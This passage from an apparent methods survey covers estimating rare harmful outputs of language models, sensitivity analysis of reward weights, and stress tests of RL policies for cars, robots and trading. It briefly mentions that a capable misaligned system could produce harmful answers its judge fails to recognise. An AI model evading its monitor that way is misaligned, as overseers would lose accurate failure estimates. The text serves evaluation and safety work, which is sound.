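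Testing one answer per query missed much of the risk. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 test queries when it answered each once, using its most likely wording. After 10,000 random samples per query, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and overall they matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

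The comparison is weakest at the lowest failure rates. A query with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 produces one harmful answer on average in the 10,000 plain samples used as the reference. A single failure is consistent with any true rate from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. Angell and colleagues also excluded queries for which the reference sample contained no failures.

Another language model then reworded 309 of the queries 25 times each. The rewordings were not optimized to be more effective, but the estimated rates often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one query to the model Phi-4, the rate rose from about 1 in a million for the original wording to 19% for the riskiest one. If users chose among those 25 wordings equally often, the riskiest wording alone would bring the overall rate to at least 0.76%, about 8,000 times the rate for the original query. Plain sampling confirmed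 that the wordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner.

The failure rate for one wording is therefore a poor estimate of a model's failure rate in use. Using 30% of the reworded queries, Angell and colleagues accurately forecast the highest risk among the other 70%. But they split the queries at random, so different wordings of the same request could fall in both groups. Forecasting the risk of new requests would be a harder test.

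### Rarer failures and newer methods

Yang and colleagues tested importance sampling on events as rare as 1 in a billion. They chose events whose true probability they could calculate, such as the appearance of a particular word in a short text. They added up the probability that the model assigned to the word at each step instead of waiting for the word to appear. They trained a separate proposal distribution for each event, using 38,400 samples. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million in the smaller of their two models, 95% of the estimates made with 128 further samples were typically within a factor of about 15 of the true probability.

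The advantage shrank for more complicated events. When three words had to appear in any order, the method needed one-eleventh as much computing as plain sampling for the rarest of five events, but more for the other four. The models were also small, with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues say that tests on realistic failures remain difficult because no verified reference rates exist for them.

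Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use the original model instead of an altered one. They pause it partway through many answers, group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in failure, and generate more continuations for the groups that seem most likely to fail. Suppose 2 of 100 unfinished answers seem likely to fail. The method might replace them with 50 copies that share their total weight of 2%, so each copy counts for 0.04%. If 5 of the 50 copies end in failure, they add 0.2% to the estimate.

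Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average no matter how the evaluator forms the groups, although poor groups make it less precise. The samples also remain usable when an institution changes the definition of failure by revising its value weights or its limit, whereas a proposal built for the old definition may not cover the new one.

### Errors that more samples do not remove

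All these methods estimate how often the judge flags a failure. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and the judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers. The measured rate is then about 11 in 10,000, and extra samples make that figure more precise without correcting it. Missing 30% of harmful answers distorts the estimate less, making it 30% too low. But if the judge misses one type of failure entirely, that type adds nothing to the estimate, however common it is. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful answers that its judge does not recognise.

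When a policy may be used only if its estimated failure rate is below a limit, an underestimate can let through a policy that exceeds the limit, and an overestimate can block an acceptable one. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared several estimators on very small language models, for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Some importance sampling methods often found no failures and estimated the probability as zero. Another method tended to overestimate. It did best when the comparison penalised underestimates heavily, but a less biased method usually did better when both kinds of error counted about equally.

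Finally, the test queries must resemble those the model will receive. Jones and colleagues assume that both come from the same distribution and do not study shifts in that distribution. Users may find new applications for a model, and people who want harmful answers can adjust their queries after each refusal. If an evaluator knows how the mix of queries has changed, reweighting can correct the estimate for queries that the test already covered. New kinds of query require new tests, and the developer may discover such queries only by monitoring the model in use.

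## Sensitivity analysis of value weights

Evaluators can run more tests to learn how often a policy fails, but they can't determine how much each failure should count this way. In a sensitivity analysis, they address this uncertainty by varying the value weights over a range and recording how the policy's score and tail measures change, and whether its acceptance changes.

### Setting up the analysis

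The evaluator first lists every weight and fixes one of them as the unit. In the two-policy example, the weight on output can stay at 1, so the other weights are measured in units of output. Without a fixed unit, doubling every weight would look like a change in values even though the priorities were the same.

Each remaining weight then needs a range and a reason for it. Some ranges come from measurement. For example, repair bills might put the cost of switch damage between 5 and 15. Others come from disagreement, as when the people affected might give an adverse step a weight anywhere between 1.8 and 2.2. Governments publish monetary values for a few outcomes. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, suggest pricing all driving outcomes in money, and note that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

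Any weight can go from looking harmless to looking important as the range over which it is varied widens. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, warn that modellers may adjust their ranges until the result looks acceptable.

The next choice is between re-scoring and retraining. Re-scoring applies new weights to the recorded runs of a fixed policy. It takes almost no computation and shows whether the existing policy is still acceptable. Retraining shows which policy the developers would have built under other weights. It takes several training runs per setting because policies can differ by chance even under the same reward, as in the sepsis study. A compromise is to train policies at a few settings and re-score all of them at every setting. Regret is then the shortfall from the best of these policies, so the true regret may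 be higher.

For each setting, the evaluator records the outcomes, the regret and the preferred policy. With limits of ε = 5% and κ = 40, the example gives:

| Weights | A's expected utility | B's expected utility | B's regret | Within the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 8.80 | 8.86 | 0 | B |
| Adverse step costs 1.8 | 9.54 | 9.60 | 0 | B |
| Adverse step costs 2.2 | 8.05 | 8.12 | 0 | neither |
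| Switch damage costs 5 | 10.46 | 8.86 | 1.60 | B |
| Switch damage costs 15 | 7.13 | 8.86 | 0 | B |

The outcomes are the same in every row because re-scoring does not change the policies' behaviour. The weight on switch damage affects which policy scores higher, and the weight on an adverse step affects whether any policy is acceptable.

Break-even analysis finds the exact weights at which these results change. In the example, the ranking reverses at a switch-damage weight of 9.8, and B exceeds the CVaR limit once the weight on an adverse step is above 2.13. People then only have to judge whether the right weight lies above or below each of these values. Health economists use the same method. *Cost-effectiveness of biofire assay for respiratory infection testing* calculates how expensive a diagnostic test could become before it exceeded the British limit of £20,000 per year of healthy life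 gained.

### Changing one weight at a time

The table above changes one weight at a time and keeps the others at their nominal values. This method is popular because any change in the result must come from the weight that was changed. Saltelli and colleagues accept it only for linear models, in which the effects of separate changes add up. The expected utility of a fixed policy is linear in the weights, so the method works for it, but violation probabilities and pass-or-fail verdicts are not linear.

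Policy A shows the difference under the looser limits of ε = 10% and κ = 50, which it meets at the nominal weights:

| Cost of an adverse step | Cost of switch damage | A's violation probability | A's CVaR | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 10 | 7.8% | 47.4 | pass |
| 2.1 | 10 | 7.8% | 49.3 | pass |
| 2.0 | 12 | 7.8% | 49.4 | pass |
| 2.1 | 12 | 9.6% | 51.3 | fail |

Neither change alone affects the violation probability. A run that turns adverse at step 5 totals −37.2 at the nominal weights, −38.8 with only the first change and −39.2 with only the second. With both changes it totals −40.8 and violates the limit of −40. An evaluator who changed one weight at a time would report that A passes in every case.

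The problem with varying one weight at a time gets worse as the number of weights grows. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* gives a geometric argument for this, which Saltelli and colleagues repeat. With three weights, the possible combinations form a cube with the nominal values at its centre. Moving one weight at a time reaches the middle of each face but never a corner, where all three weights are extreme. All the tested points lie within a sphere that fits inside the cube and fills about half its volume. With ten weights, the corresponding sphere fills only 0.25% of the space, and each corner is more than three times as far from the centre as any tested point.

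Interactions also matter outside toy examples. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) describes a diagnostic model in which two test results interact strongly, so varying either one alone gives misleading results for the probability of disease. Yet Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 2012 to 2017 and found that about a third used one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis. Fewer than a tenth of the papers had a clearly linear model.

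The simplest joint analysis tests every combination of low and high values. Ten weights have 1,024 combinations, which is easy when re-scoring stored runs but usually unaffordable when retraining. Variance-based methods instead draw all the weights at random and divide the variance of the result among them. A weight's first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone fixed that weight:

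index of weight i = Var(E[result | wᵢ]) / Var(result)

Suppose the two weights in the example are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere in their ranges. The weight on switch damage then accounts for 83% of the variance in A's expected utility, and the weight on adverse steps for 17%. For A's CVaR, the shares are 63% and 37%, because the worst runs contain about 19 adverse steps and the average run fewer than 4. A ranking of weights by importance therefore applies only to the result being analysed.

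According to *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026), computing these indices takes roughly r(p + 2) model evaluations for p weights, where r is the number of base samples. With ten weights and 1,000 base samples, that is 12,000 evaluations.

### The policy acceptability curve

Randomly drawing parameter values can also show how much confidence a chosen policy deserves. *Sensitivity Analysis in Sequential Decision Models* (Chen, Ayer and Chhatwal, 2017) develops such a method for medical treatment. Their conference abstract, *Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis in Sequential Decision Models* (2015), applies it to a choice among three HIV drugs with ten opportunities to change treatment. There were 206 trillion feasible treatment sequences, too many to compare one by one, so they used an algorithm that finds the best policy for any set of parameters.

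The first analysis drew values for one parameter at a time, solved for the best policy 10,000 times, and counted how often it was identical to the baseline policy. This count shows which parameters matter, but a trivial difference in one decision counts as complete disagreement. The second analysis drew all the parameters together and measured how far the baseline policy fell short of the best policy in each draw. The policy acceptability curve plots the share of draws in which the shortfall stays within a given tolerance. In the HIV example, the shortfall was within a 20% tolerance in 85% of draws.

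The method works equally well for value weights. In the two-policy example, let the cost of switch damage, d, be equally likely to lie anywhere from 5 to 15, with the other weights at their nominal values. B is acceptable at tolerance t if:

8.86 ≥ (1 − t)(12.12 − 0.332d)

At a tolerance of 10%, this holds whenever d is at least 6.8, which is 82% of the range. The same calculation at other tolerances gives both curves:

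| Tolerated shortfall | Draws in which A is acceptable | Draws in which B is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48% | 52% |
| 5% | 61% | 66% |
| 10% | 75% | 82% |
| 15% | 88% | 99% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% |

At zero tolerance, each policy is best in about half of the draws, but neither ever scores more than 20% below the best. These percentages depend on where zero is set on the scale. Adding 100 points to every run's score would put both policies within 2% of the best in every draw without changing any decision. Setting the tolerance in points instead of percentages avoids this problem.

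The curve also does not measure tail risk. At a tolerance of 10%, A is acceptable in 75% of draws, although its CVaR is above 42 in all of them, over the limit of 40. An evaluator can also report the share of draws in which a policy meets its limits. If the cost of an adverse step is drawn uniformly from 1.8 to 2.2, B exceeds the CVaR limit in 18% of draws.

### What a collision penalty implies

Break-even analysis can also start from the weights and solve for an event rate. Knox and colleagues did this for rewards that researchers had used to train self-driving cars. They calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same. Their test uses the total reward, G, of three trips: one that succeeds, one that ends in a crash halfway, and one in which the car never moves. If driving succeeds with probability p, the two options tie when:

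G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

At this indifference point there are p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash, and the trip with the crash covers half the distance. Therefore:

kilometres per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

In their illustration, a crash scores −10, staying parked −5 and a success 10, so driving and parking score equally when the probability of success, p, is 0.25. On 1 km trips, this equals 0.83 km per collision, and any car that averages more than that scores better than a parked one. To raise the indifference point to a million kilometres per collision, the crash would have to score about −15 million.

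Of the ten papers from 2017 to 2020 that Knox and colleagues studied in detail, nine gave enough information to compare the scores for crashing and staying parked. In seven of the nine, a drive certain to end in a crash scored higher than staying parked. One of these seven rewards, published with the driving simulator CARLA, gave 1 point per metre of progress and subtracted at most 0.00002 points for collision damage. A car that crashed after 500 metres scored about 500, compared with 0 for a parked car. The car still had some incentive to avoid collisions during training, because a crash ended the run and lost it the points for the remaining distance.

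None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American, as estimated by Knox and colleagues. The strictest reward came from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, whose collision penalty grows with the square of the speed. On a 40-metre trip at its average speed of 1.35 metres per second, a success scores about −31, standing still until time runs out scores −120, and a crash scores about −2,340. Driving and standing still therefore score equally on average at about 1 km per collision. Knox and colleagues give the crash score as −516, which matches a penalty without the speed term and would lower the distance to 0.2 km. By their estimate, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager and still score higher than a parked car under this reward.

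The human benchmark is rough. Knox and colleagues took the rate of police-reported crashes for the age group and multiplied it by 37 to allow for drunkenness. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, to which road-safety standards do not apply. But the rewards are so far from the benchmark that better estimates would be unlikely to close the gap.

One objection is that a realistic penalty could ruin training. An untrained policy crashes often, so under a heavy penalty it does best by staying parked, and it may never gather the experience it needs to improve. Knox and colleagues reply that developers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the policy improves. Even a lenient penalty would have to rise during training, because the penalty that discourages crashes without discouraging driving depends on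 how well the car currently drives.

The reply separates the weights that help a policy learn from the weights that express what people want. Only the second kind belongs in an acceptance test. The audit therefore shows that the rewards used to train the cars could not serve as a safety standard, but not that the cars crashed as often as those rewards allowed. Most of the papers also judged their policies by other measures.

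All eight groups that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their driving rewards had used trial and error. The audit covers research practice up to 2020 and does not cover the cars now on the road, but setting weights by hand has continued elsewhere in robotics. In *MAPL*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained four-legged robots using a language model's judgements of speed control, stability and smoothness, but still chose the weights on the three scores themselves. They gave smoothness a weight of 0.1 on flat ground and 0.25 on stairs, against 1.5 for speed control.

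### Why total reward is a poor guide

Changing a weight changes both the behaviour that training produces and the scale on which the evaluator measures it. Total reward mixes the two effects, so it can stay constant when behaviour changes, or vary widely when it doesn't.

*A reinforcement learning-driven adaptive hybrid PLC-RF communication architecture* (Mohamed, Shafea and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the first. Its policy decides whether an electricity meter sends each message over the power line or by radio. The reward combines message loss, delay and signal quality, with bonuses for choosing the better-scoring channel and for using radio. The researchers raised and lowered each of four weights by 25% and 50%, retraining the policy from scratch each time.

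Halving the penalty for power-line delay lowered the total reward of the PPO-trained policy from 1,287.2 to 1,286.2, or less than 0.1%. Its F1 score, which measures how well its choices match the correct ones on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 87.7 to 75.2. Total reward changes little here because even a poor policy earns most of it. Always using the power line scores 1,240.8, and choosing at random scores 1,161.5. The smaller penalty also adds about 2 points to the reward for each message sent over the power line, which can offset worse choices.

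Mohamed and colleagues conclude that the policy is robust, but their results don't show whether it is. They used one random seed per setting. When they trained the policy with ten other seeds at the nominal weights, the F1 score averaged 63.9 with a standard deviation of 7.4, so a drop of 12.5 points could be chance. The F1 score also depends on the reward formula, because the correct channel is defined as the one with the higher reward. The sensitivity table omits message loss and delay, which would show how the change affected users.

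A cyber-defence study shows the reverse pattern. Wushishi, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Co-ADAM*, trained a policy to protect an industrial network by choosing among four combinations of defences, including decoys that trap attackers. They halved and doubled each reward weight separately:

| Weight | Change in total reward when halved | Change in total reward when doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping attacks | −61.1% | +122.2% |
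| Deceiving attackers | −19.0% | +38.1% |
| Infections in critical zones | not given | −48.1% |

The policy stopped the same share of attacks at every setting. In the first two rows, doubling a weight has twice the effect of halving it, as the formula E[U] = w · V implies when the average outcomes V stay fixed. Doubling a weight adds that outcome's whole contribution to the score again, while halving it removes half. The 122.2% therefore means only that stopping attacks contributes 122% of the nominal total, and penalties bring the sum down to 100%.

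Wushishi and colleagues take the constant rate of stopped attacks as a sign that the policy is robust to the choice of weights. But they appear to have re-scored the same behaviour under different weights, and a fixed policy stops the same attacks however it is scored. To test whether the weights affect what the policy learns, they would have to retrain it at each setting and compare attacks stopped, infections and false alarms.

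### Probabilities or ranges

Analysts disagree about whether an uncertain value should have a probability distribution or only a range. *Strengthening the evidence-base of integrated care for people with multi-morbidity in Europe* uses probability distributions to compare healthcare programmes. It draws the weights on several criteria and each programme's scores from these distributions, then calculates the probability that each programme is the preferred one. It also repeats the comparison with weights from different groups of people.

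*Efficient Discovery of Cost-effective Policies in Sequential, Medical Decision-Making Problems* applies the second approach to willingness to pay, the amount a health system will spend for a given health benefit. Since no value is universally accepted, it proposes giving policymakers a menu of the policies that are each best for some value in a reasonable range.

*Personalized Patient Care under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2024) explains how to make decisions without probabilities. The decision-maker first discards every dominated option, that is, any option for which another is at least as good in all cases and better in some. There is no optimal way to choose among the remaining options, only various reasonable ways. Manski writes about uncertain treatment effects, but the argument also applies to value weights. In the two-policy example, neither policy dominates, because A is better when the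 weight on switch damage is below 9.8 and B is better when it is above 9.8.

The better approach depends on why the weight is uncertain. If the cost of switch damage is uncertain because few repair bills exist, a probability distribution describes the uncertainty well, and more bills would narrow it. The cost of an adverse step may instead be uncertain because people disagree. If half of them say 1.8 and half say 2.2, nobody holds the average of 2.0, and no measurement will reveal which half is right. A range shows this disagreement. The diagnostic-test study uses both approaches, giving a distribution to the quality of life of partially recovered patients, which surveys can estimate, and reporting its results over a range of willingness to pay.

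The choice of policy can depend on the range of value weights even when no probabilities are assigned to them. *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models* (Steimle et al., 2021) describes two ways to choose a policy when several sets of rewards are plausible. One maximises a weighted average of the policy's value across the sets, and the other minimises the largest regret. For switch damage between 5 and 15, B's largest regret is 1.60, when damage is 5, and A's is 1.73, when damage is 15. Minimising the largest regret therefore selects B. If the range ends at 14 instead, A's largest regret falls to 1.40 and the same rule selects A.

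A uniform distribution gives the same two answers. With two policies and one weight, both methods amount to checking whether the midpoint of the range is above or below the break-even weight of 9.8. Justifying the end points therefore matters as much as choosing between the methods.

### Deciding which weight to investigate

*Decision Flexibility* (Chávez and Shachter, 1995) recommends using the value of information, rather than the size of the effect on the score, to choose which single weight to study more closely. The value of information depends on whether learning the weight's true value could change the decision. The paper also defines the brittleness of an option as its average regret when an uncertain quantity is equally likely to take any value in its range. For the option with the highest expected utility, brittleness equals the most that anyone should pay to learn that quantity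 before choosing.

In the example, suppose again that switch damage is equally likely to cost anything from 5 to 15. B has the higher expected utility and is the default choice. Learning the true cost helps only if it is below 9.8, in which case the evaluator would switch to A and gain 0.332 points for each point below 9.8. The average gain over the whole range is:

0.332 × (4.8² / 2) / 10 = 0.38 points per run

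A study of repair costs is therefore worth at most 0.38 points per run, and less if it leaves some uncertainty. Learning the cost of an adverse step is worth nothing by this measure, because that cost changes both scores equally, by up to 0.74 points, so B stays ahead.

Applying the acceptance limits reverses this priority. With ε = 5%, κ = 40 and an adverse step at its nominal cost of 2, A fails and B passes at every switch-damage cost from 5 to 15. Learning the cost of switch damage would therefore change neither result, but learning the cost of an adverse step would overturn the acceptance of B in 18% of cases. An evaluator who applies the limits before comparing averages should ask people about adverse steps before collecting more repair bills.

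## Stress tests for more frequent and more severe adverse events

Re-scoring old runs is enough when value weights change, but more frequent or longer adverse events usually require new runs. A stress test produces these runs by testing a fixed policy under conditions deliberately worse than nominal.

### The procedure

The evaluator first freezes the policy, including any rules for human oversight and the tools it may use, and writes down the nominal conditions. In the two-policy example, these are a 2% chance of a switch per step, a cost of 2 per adverse step and a run of 20 steps. The evaluator then worsens one condition at a time, in steps, and records the same three measures each time. For policy B, with limits of ε = 5% and κ = 40, the results are:

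| Condition changed | Expected utility | Violation probability | CVaR | Within the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (nominal) | 8.9 | 2.0% | 37.6 | yes |
| Frequency: switch rate 4% | 0.2 | 4.0% | 39.4 | yes |
| Frequency: switch rate 6% | −6.6 | 6.0% | 40.0 | no |
| Severity: adverse step costs 2.1 | 8.5 | 2.0% | 39.5 | yes |
| Severity: adverse step costs 2.2 | 8.1 | 4.0% | 41.4 | no |
| Duration: run of 21 steps | 8.8 | 2.0% | 39.6 | yes |
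| Duration: run of 22 steps | 8.7 | 4.0% | 41.6 | no |

B still passes when switches are twice as frequent, but it fails when the run is two steps longer. A switch is permanent, so a longer run prolongs the adverse conditions. The two extra steps double the violation probability. They lower B's expected utility by only 0.1 points, because most runs contain no switch and earn 2 points more. Duffey claims that tail risk can worsen while expected utility barely changes. In his example, this is true of a longer run but not of a doubled switch rate.

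When a change happens can matter as much as how large it is. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for policies that control a simulated robot arm, compares changes made before a run with similar changes made during it. One policy, LingBot-VA, succeeded 57% of the time when the place where it had to put an object moved before the run, but 29% when it moved partway through. With changes to the camera, it succeeded 6% of the time when they came before the run and 61% when they came during it. Testing changes at only one of these times is therefore a poor substitute for testing both.

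Single runs do not reveal clustering. Suppose 100 copies of B operate at once, and each has a 2% chance of a switch at step 1, the only switch that makes it violate the limit. If switches are independent, two copies violate the limit on average, and the chance that ten or more do is below 1 in 10,000. If one common cause switches all the copies together, the average is still two, but there is a 2% chance that all 100 violate the limit. To test for clustering, the evaluator has to raise the shared part of the hazard in steps and measure the total loss across all copies.

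### How many runs each step needs

All stress-test figures are estimates, but Duffey's 200,000 runs per policy make those for policy B precise under nominal conditions. The 95% intervals are 1.97% to 2.09% for its violation probability and 37.5 to 37.7 for its CVaR.

Smaller tests may be inconclusive. At a 4% switch rate, B violates the limit in 4% of runs, so a test of 1,000 runs has about 40 violations. The 95% upper bound on the violation rate is then 5.2%, and an evaluator who requires a bound below 5% has to reject B. With 400 violations in 10,000 runs, the bound is 4.3% and B passes.

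Duffey recommends comparing policies with common random numbers, which means exposing both policies to the same simulated events. In the example, A and B would face a switch at the same step in each pair of runs. The standard error of the difference between their averages is about 0.96 points with 1,000 independent runs of each policy, but about 0.18 with 1,000 matched pairs. Independent runs would need to be about 27 times as numerous to reach the same precision.

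### A certification test with changed mass and friction

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a pass-or-fail test for buyers who can query a policy but cannot inspect it. The buyer runs 10,000 episodes in each setting. An episode fails if the policy does not complete its task or exceeds a fixed safety-cost budget. The policy passes a setting only if the upper confidence bound on its failure rate is at most 5%.

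Testing more settings makes it more likely that at least one bound is wrong by chance. GS and colleagues therefore apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error among the settings. To be 90% confident that all nine bounds hold, they calculate each at about 98.9% confidence.

They tested four policies that steer a simulated car to a goal. Two came from the standard training methods PPO and TRPO. The other two came from Lagrangian versions of these methods, which penalise unsafe behaviour and adjust the weight of the penalty during training. The researchers set the car's mass and the friction to 75%, 100% or 125% of normal, giving nine combinations:

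| Policy | Failure rate, unchanged car | Range over nine settings | Settings passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 19.9% | 18.2–21.6% | 0 |
| TRPO | 20.1% | 17.4–21.9% | 0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 14.5% | 10.8–18.1% | 0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 4.8% | 4.6–5.3% | 0 |

All four policies failed with the unchanged car too, so the changes in mass and friction did not cause the failures. TRPO-Lagrangian failed narrowly, with upper bounds from 5.1% to 5.8%, although its measured rate was below 5% in eight of the nine settings. Such a result means there is too little evidence to accept the policy, but it does not show that the policy is unacceptable.

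When the policy's rate is this close to the limit, whether it passes often depends on chance. In a separate series of tests, the same policy failed with accurate controls, where its measured rate was 4.6%, and passed with random errors of 5% in its actions, where the rate was 4.4%. If its true rate is about 4.7% in every setting, it will pass in roughly one setting in six, and it would need about 26,000 episodes per setting for an even chance of passing. In the same series, the policy passed under moderately randomised physics but failed at two milder levels. GS and colleagues interpret that pass as a sign of tolerance, but it may also be due to chance.

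Friction also had opposite effects on different policies. Raising friction from low to high increased PPO's failure rate from about 19% to 21%, but reduced PPO-Lagrangian's from 18% to 11%, because PPO-Lagrangian completed its task more often at high friction. An evaluator who chose slippery ground as the harsh case would therefore have tested PPO at the friction level where it failed least often.

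Sensor errors had a far larger effect than changes in mass or friction. Random errors of 5% in what the car observed raised TRPO-Lagrangian's failure rate from 4.6% to 74%. In a related task with a simpler robot, TRPO-Lagrangian passed under nominal conditions with a failure rate of 2.9%, against 12.3% for plain TRPO. With 10% errors in both observations and actions, TRPO-Lagrangian did worse than plain TRPO, failing in 68% of episodes against 38%. GS and colleagues trained each policy only once, so this reversal may not hold for the training methods in general.

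The car tests also show why task failures have to be counted as well as safety violations. As sensor errors rose from 0% to 10%, the share of PPO's episodes that exceeded the safety budget fell from 19.5% to 13.8%, which on its own would suggest that faulty sensors made the car safer. But the share in which PPO failed its task rose from 0% to 81%.

### Finding failures and estimating their frequency

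A stress test can look for failures or measure how often they occur, and Duffey requires separate reports for the two. To find failures, an evaluator may use any search that finds them quickly, including one that targets known weaknesses. But a failure rate is meaningful only under a declared distribution, either the nominal one or a stress distribution. If a search produces 300 failures in 1,000 attempts, the 30% measures how often the search finds failures, and the policy's failure rate in use could be one in a million.

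Importance sampling can estimate the failure rate under normal conditions from runs drawn from a deliberately hazardous distribution, but it needs the probability of each run under both distributions. When those probabilities are unavailable, Duffey treats the uncorrected failure rate as a conservative upper bound. This is safe only if the test over-samples every hazard that matters. Suppose fog and ice each occur in 1% of runs, and a policy fails in 0.1% of foggy runs, 50% of icy runs and no others. Its true failure rate is about 0.5%. A test of only foggy runs contains 100 times the normal amount of fog, yet it gives a failure rate of 0.1%, a fifth of the true rate.

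### Checking for acceleration

A result at one level of stress does not reveal how fast matters get worse beyond it. Taleb and Douady propose a simple check. If a bank reports its losses for a 15% fall in the stock market, they ask it to repeat the calculation for falls of 10% and 20%. If the harsher case adds more loss than the milder case removes, losses are accelerating and the bank probably has larger ones further out. As a ratio, with f(x) for the harm at stress x and Δ for the size of the change, the check is:

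H = [f(x − Δ) + f(x + Δ)] / 2f(x)

Harm that rises in a straight line gives H = 1, and accelerating harm gives a higher value.

The system from the earlier section that survives three faults a day and fails at the fourth is a clear case:

| Average number of faults per day | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% |
| 1.0 | 1.9% |
| 1.5 | 6.6% |

The two ends average 3.4%, against 1.9% in the centre, so H is about 1.8. An evaluator with only the central result would underestimate the risk, which more than triples if faults become 50% more frequent and exceeds 1.9% even if the fault rate only varies between 0.5 and 1.5 around the same average.

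Taleb and Douady illustrate the second effect with a government budget. The deficit is 200 billion at the forecast unemployment rate of 9%, 75 billion at 8%, and 550 billion at 10%. If 8% and 10% are equally likely, expected unemployment is still 9%, but the expected deficit is 312.5 billion.

A system can be unsafe even when H is at or below 1. With an average of 5 faults a day, the system fails on 73% of days. The average of the failure rates at 4 and 6 faults a day is 71%, so H is 0.96. The failure probability has stopped accelerating because it is already close to its maximum. B's CVaR follows the same pattern, at 33.9, 37.6 and 38.8 for switch rates of 1%, 2% and 3%, which gives an H of 0.97.

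The ratio also depends on where the loss scale has its zero, because adding a constant to every loss moves H towards 1. The difference between the average loss at the ends and the loss at the centre avoids this problem. In the fault example, this difference is 1.5 percentage points.

The check can also miss a threshold that lies far outside the tested range. If each of the 800 driverless cars that share 20 remote operators needs help 0.25%, 0.5% or 0.75% of the time, a simulation of 10,000 moments at each rate will almost certainly contain no overload, so the evaluator will see no difference between the rates. At a rate of 2%, more than 20 cars need help at once 13% of the time. Taleb and Douady advise widening the range until the pattern is clear. Recording the largest number of operators busy at once would also help, because that number rises well before any overload.

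To warn against single-level tests, they cite the bank Dexia, which they say ran into distress a few days after passing a stress test "with flying colors". The gap was closer to three months, since European regulators published the results in July 2011 and governments rescued the bank that October. The example still supports the warning, because Dexia collapsed soon after a test that had shown no sign of trouble.

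### Varying weights and frequency together

Sensitivity analysis changes the value weights at one event frequency, and a frequency stress test changes the frequency at one set of weights. Doing both separately can still give the wrong picture. The break-even switch damage of 9.8, for example, applies only to a switch rate of 2%. At a rate of p, the same calculation gives a break-even damage d of:

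d = 0.2(1 − p) / p

| Switch rate p | Break-even switch damage | Better policy for damage between 5 and 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.8 | A throughout |
| 2% | 9.8 | A below 9.8, B above |
| 4% | 4.8 | B throughout |

An evaluator who varies d from 5 to 15 will conclude that the weight does not matter at a switch rate of 1%, where A is better, or at 4%, where B is better. At 2%, the weight does appear to matter. Each conclusion is correct for its own switch rate, but testing a single rate doesn't show that the choice depends on the rate and the damage together. For rare switches, A is worthwhile only if the expected damage per step, roughly the switch rate times d, stays below 0.2.

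The acceptance limits also interact. B passes if only the switch rate doubles to 4% or only the cost of an adverse step rises to 2.1, but if both happen, its CVaR is 41.4 and it fails. The simplest way to catch such failures is to test every frequency with every weight. The evaluator needs new runs only for each frequency, since all the weights can be applied to the same runs.

### Several stresses at once

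Wright (2026), in *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions*, measured combined stress on an automated trading system. The system turns forecasts for futures on the S&P 500 share index into positions, minute by minute. Wright kept the system fixed and worsened its forecasts, its trading costs and the market's volatility:

| Stress | Expected loss, relative to baseline |
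|---|---|
| Forecasts too low by half a standard deviation | 69 times |
| Trading costs doubled | 2.3 times |
| Volatility raised by 50% | 22 times |
| All three | 115 times |

The combined loss exceeded the loss under every single stress, as expected when each stress does harm by itself. If the stresses did not interact, adding their three separate increases to the baseline would give a loss 92 times the baseline, so the interaction accounts for about a fifth of the total increase. In these figures the separate effects account for most of the loss, and the forecast error alone for more than half, although Wright concludes that interactions dominate. The multiples are large because the baseline loss is close to zero, at about 2 millionths of the portfolio per minute. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how often trading limits bind in one comparison system, with 16.0% of the time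 in the abstract and 10.9% in the results.

Wright defines stress testing as a search for the highest expected loss within a permitted set of conditions, and proposes tracking this loss whenever developers update the model. An update that improves results under ordinary conditions but raises the worst-case loss would then count as increasing risk. The reported worst case comes from only the few conditions in the table, so a full search would find a loss at least as high.

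The effect was much larger in the robot benchmark. Five policies succeeded in 70–88% of runs after one change to the task conditions and in 87–99% after one change to the environment. With both changes, they succeeded in 9–13% of runs, compared with the roughly 63–87% expected if the two changes caused failures independently.

Part of this collapse may come from the test itself. Five quite different policies all scored close to one in eight on the benchmark's eight tasks, as we would expect if the combined changes made seven of the tasks impossible. Human reviewers watched two runs of every altered task in each of six rounds, but the 1,648 cases they checked appear to contain only one change each. If a person or a scripted controller completed the combined tasks, that would show they are still possible.

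Other combinations in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* don't show the one-in-eight pattern. The policy π0.5 succeeded 94% of the time when the instruction changed wording but not meaning during a run, and it also coped well with a disturbance to the robot's state. When both changes occurred together, it succeeded 17.5% of the time. This is better evidence that a policy can be robust to events separately without being robust to their combination.

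### Working backwards from failure

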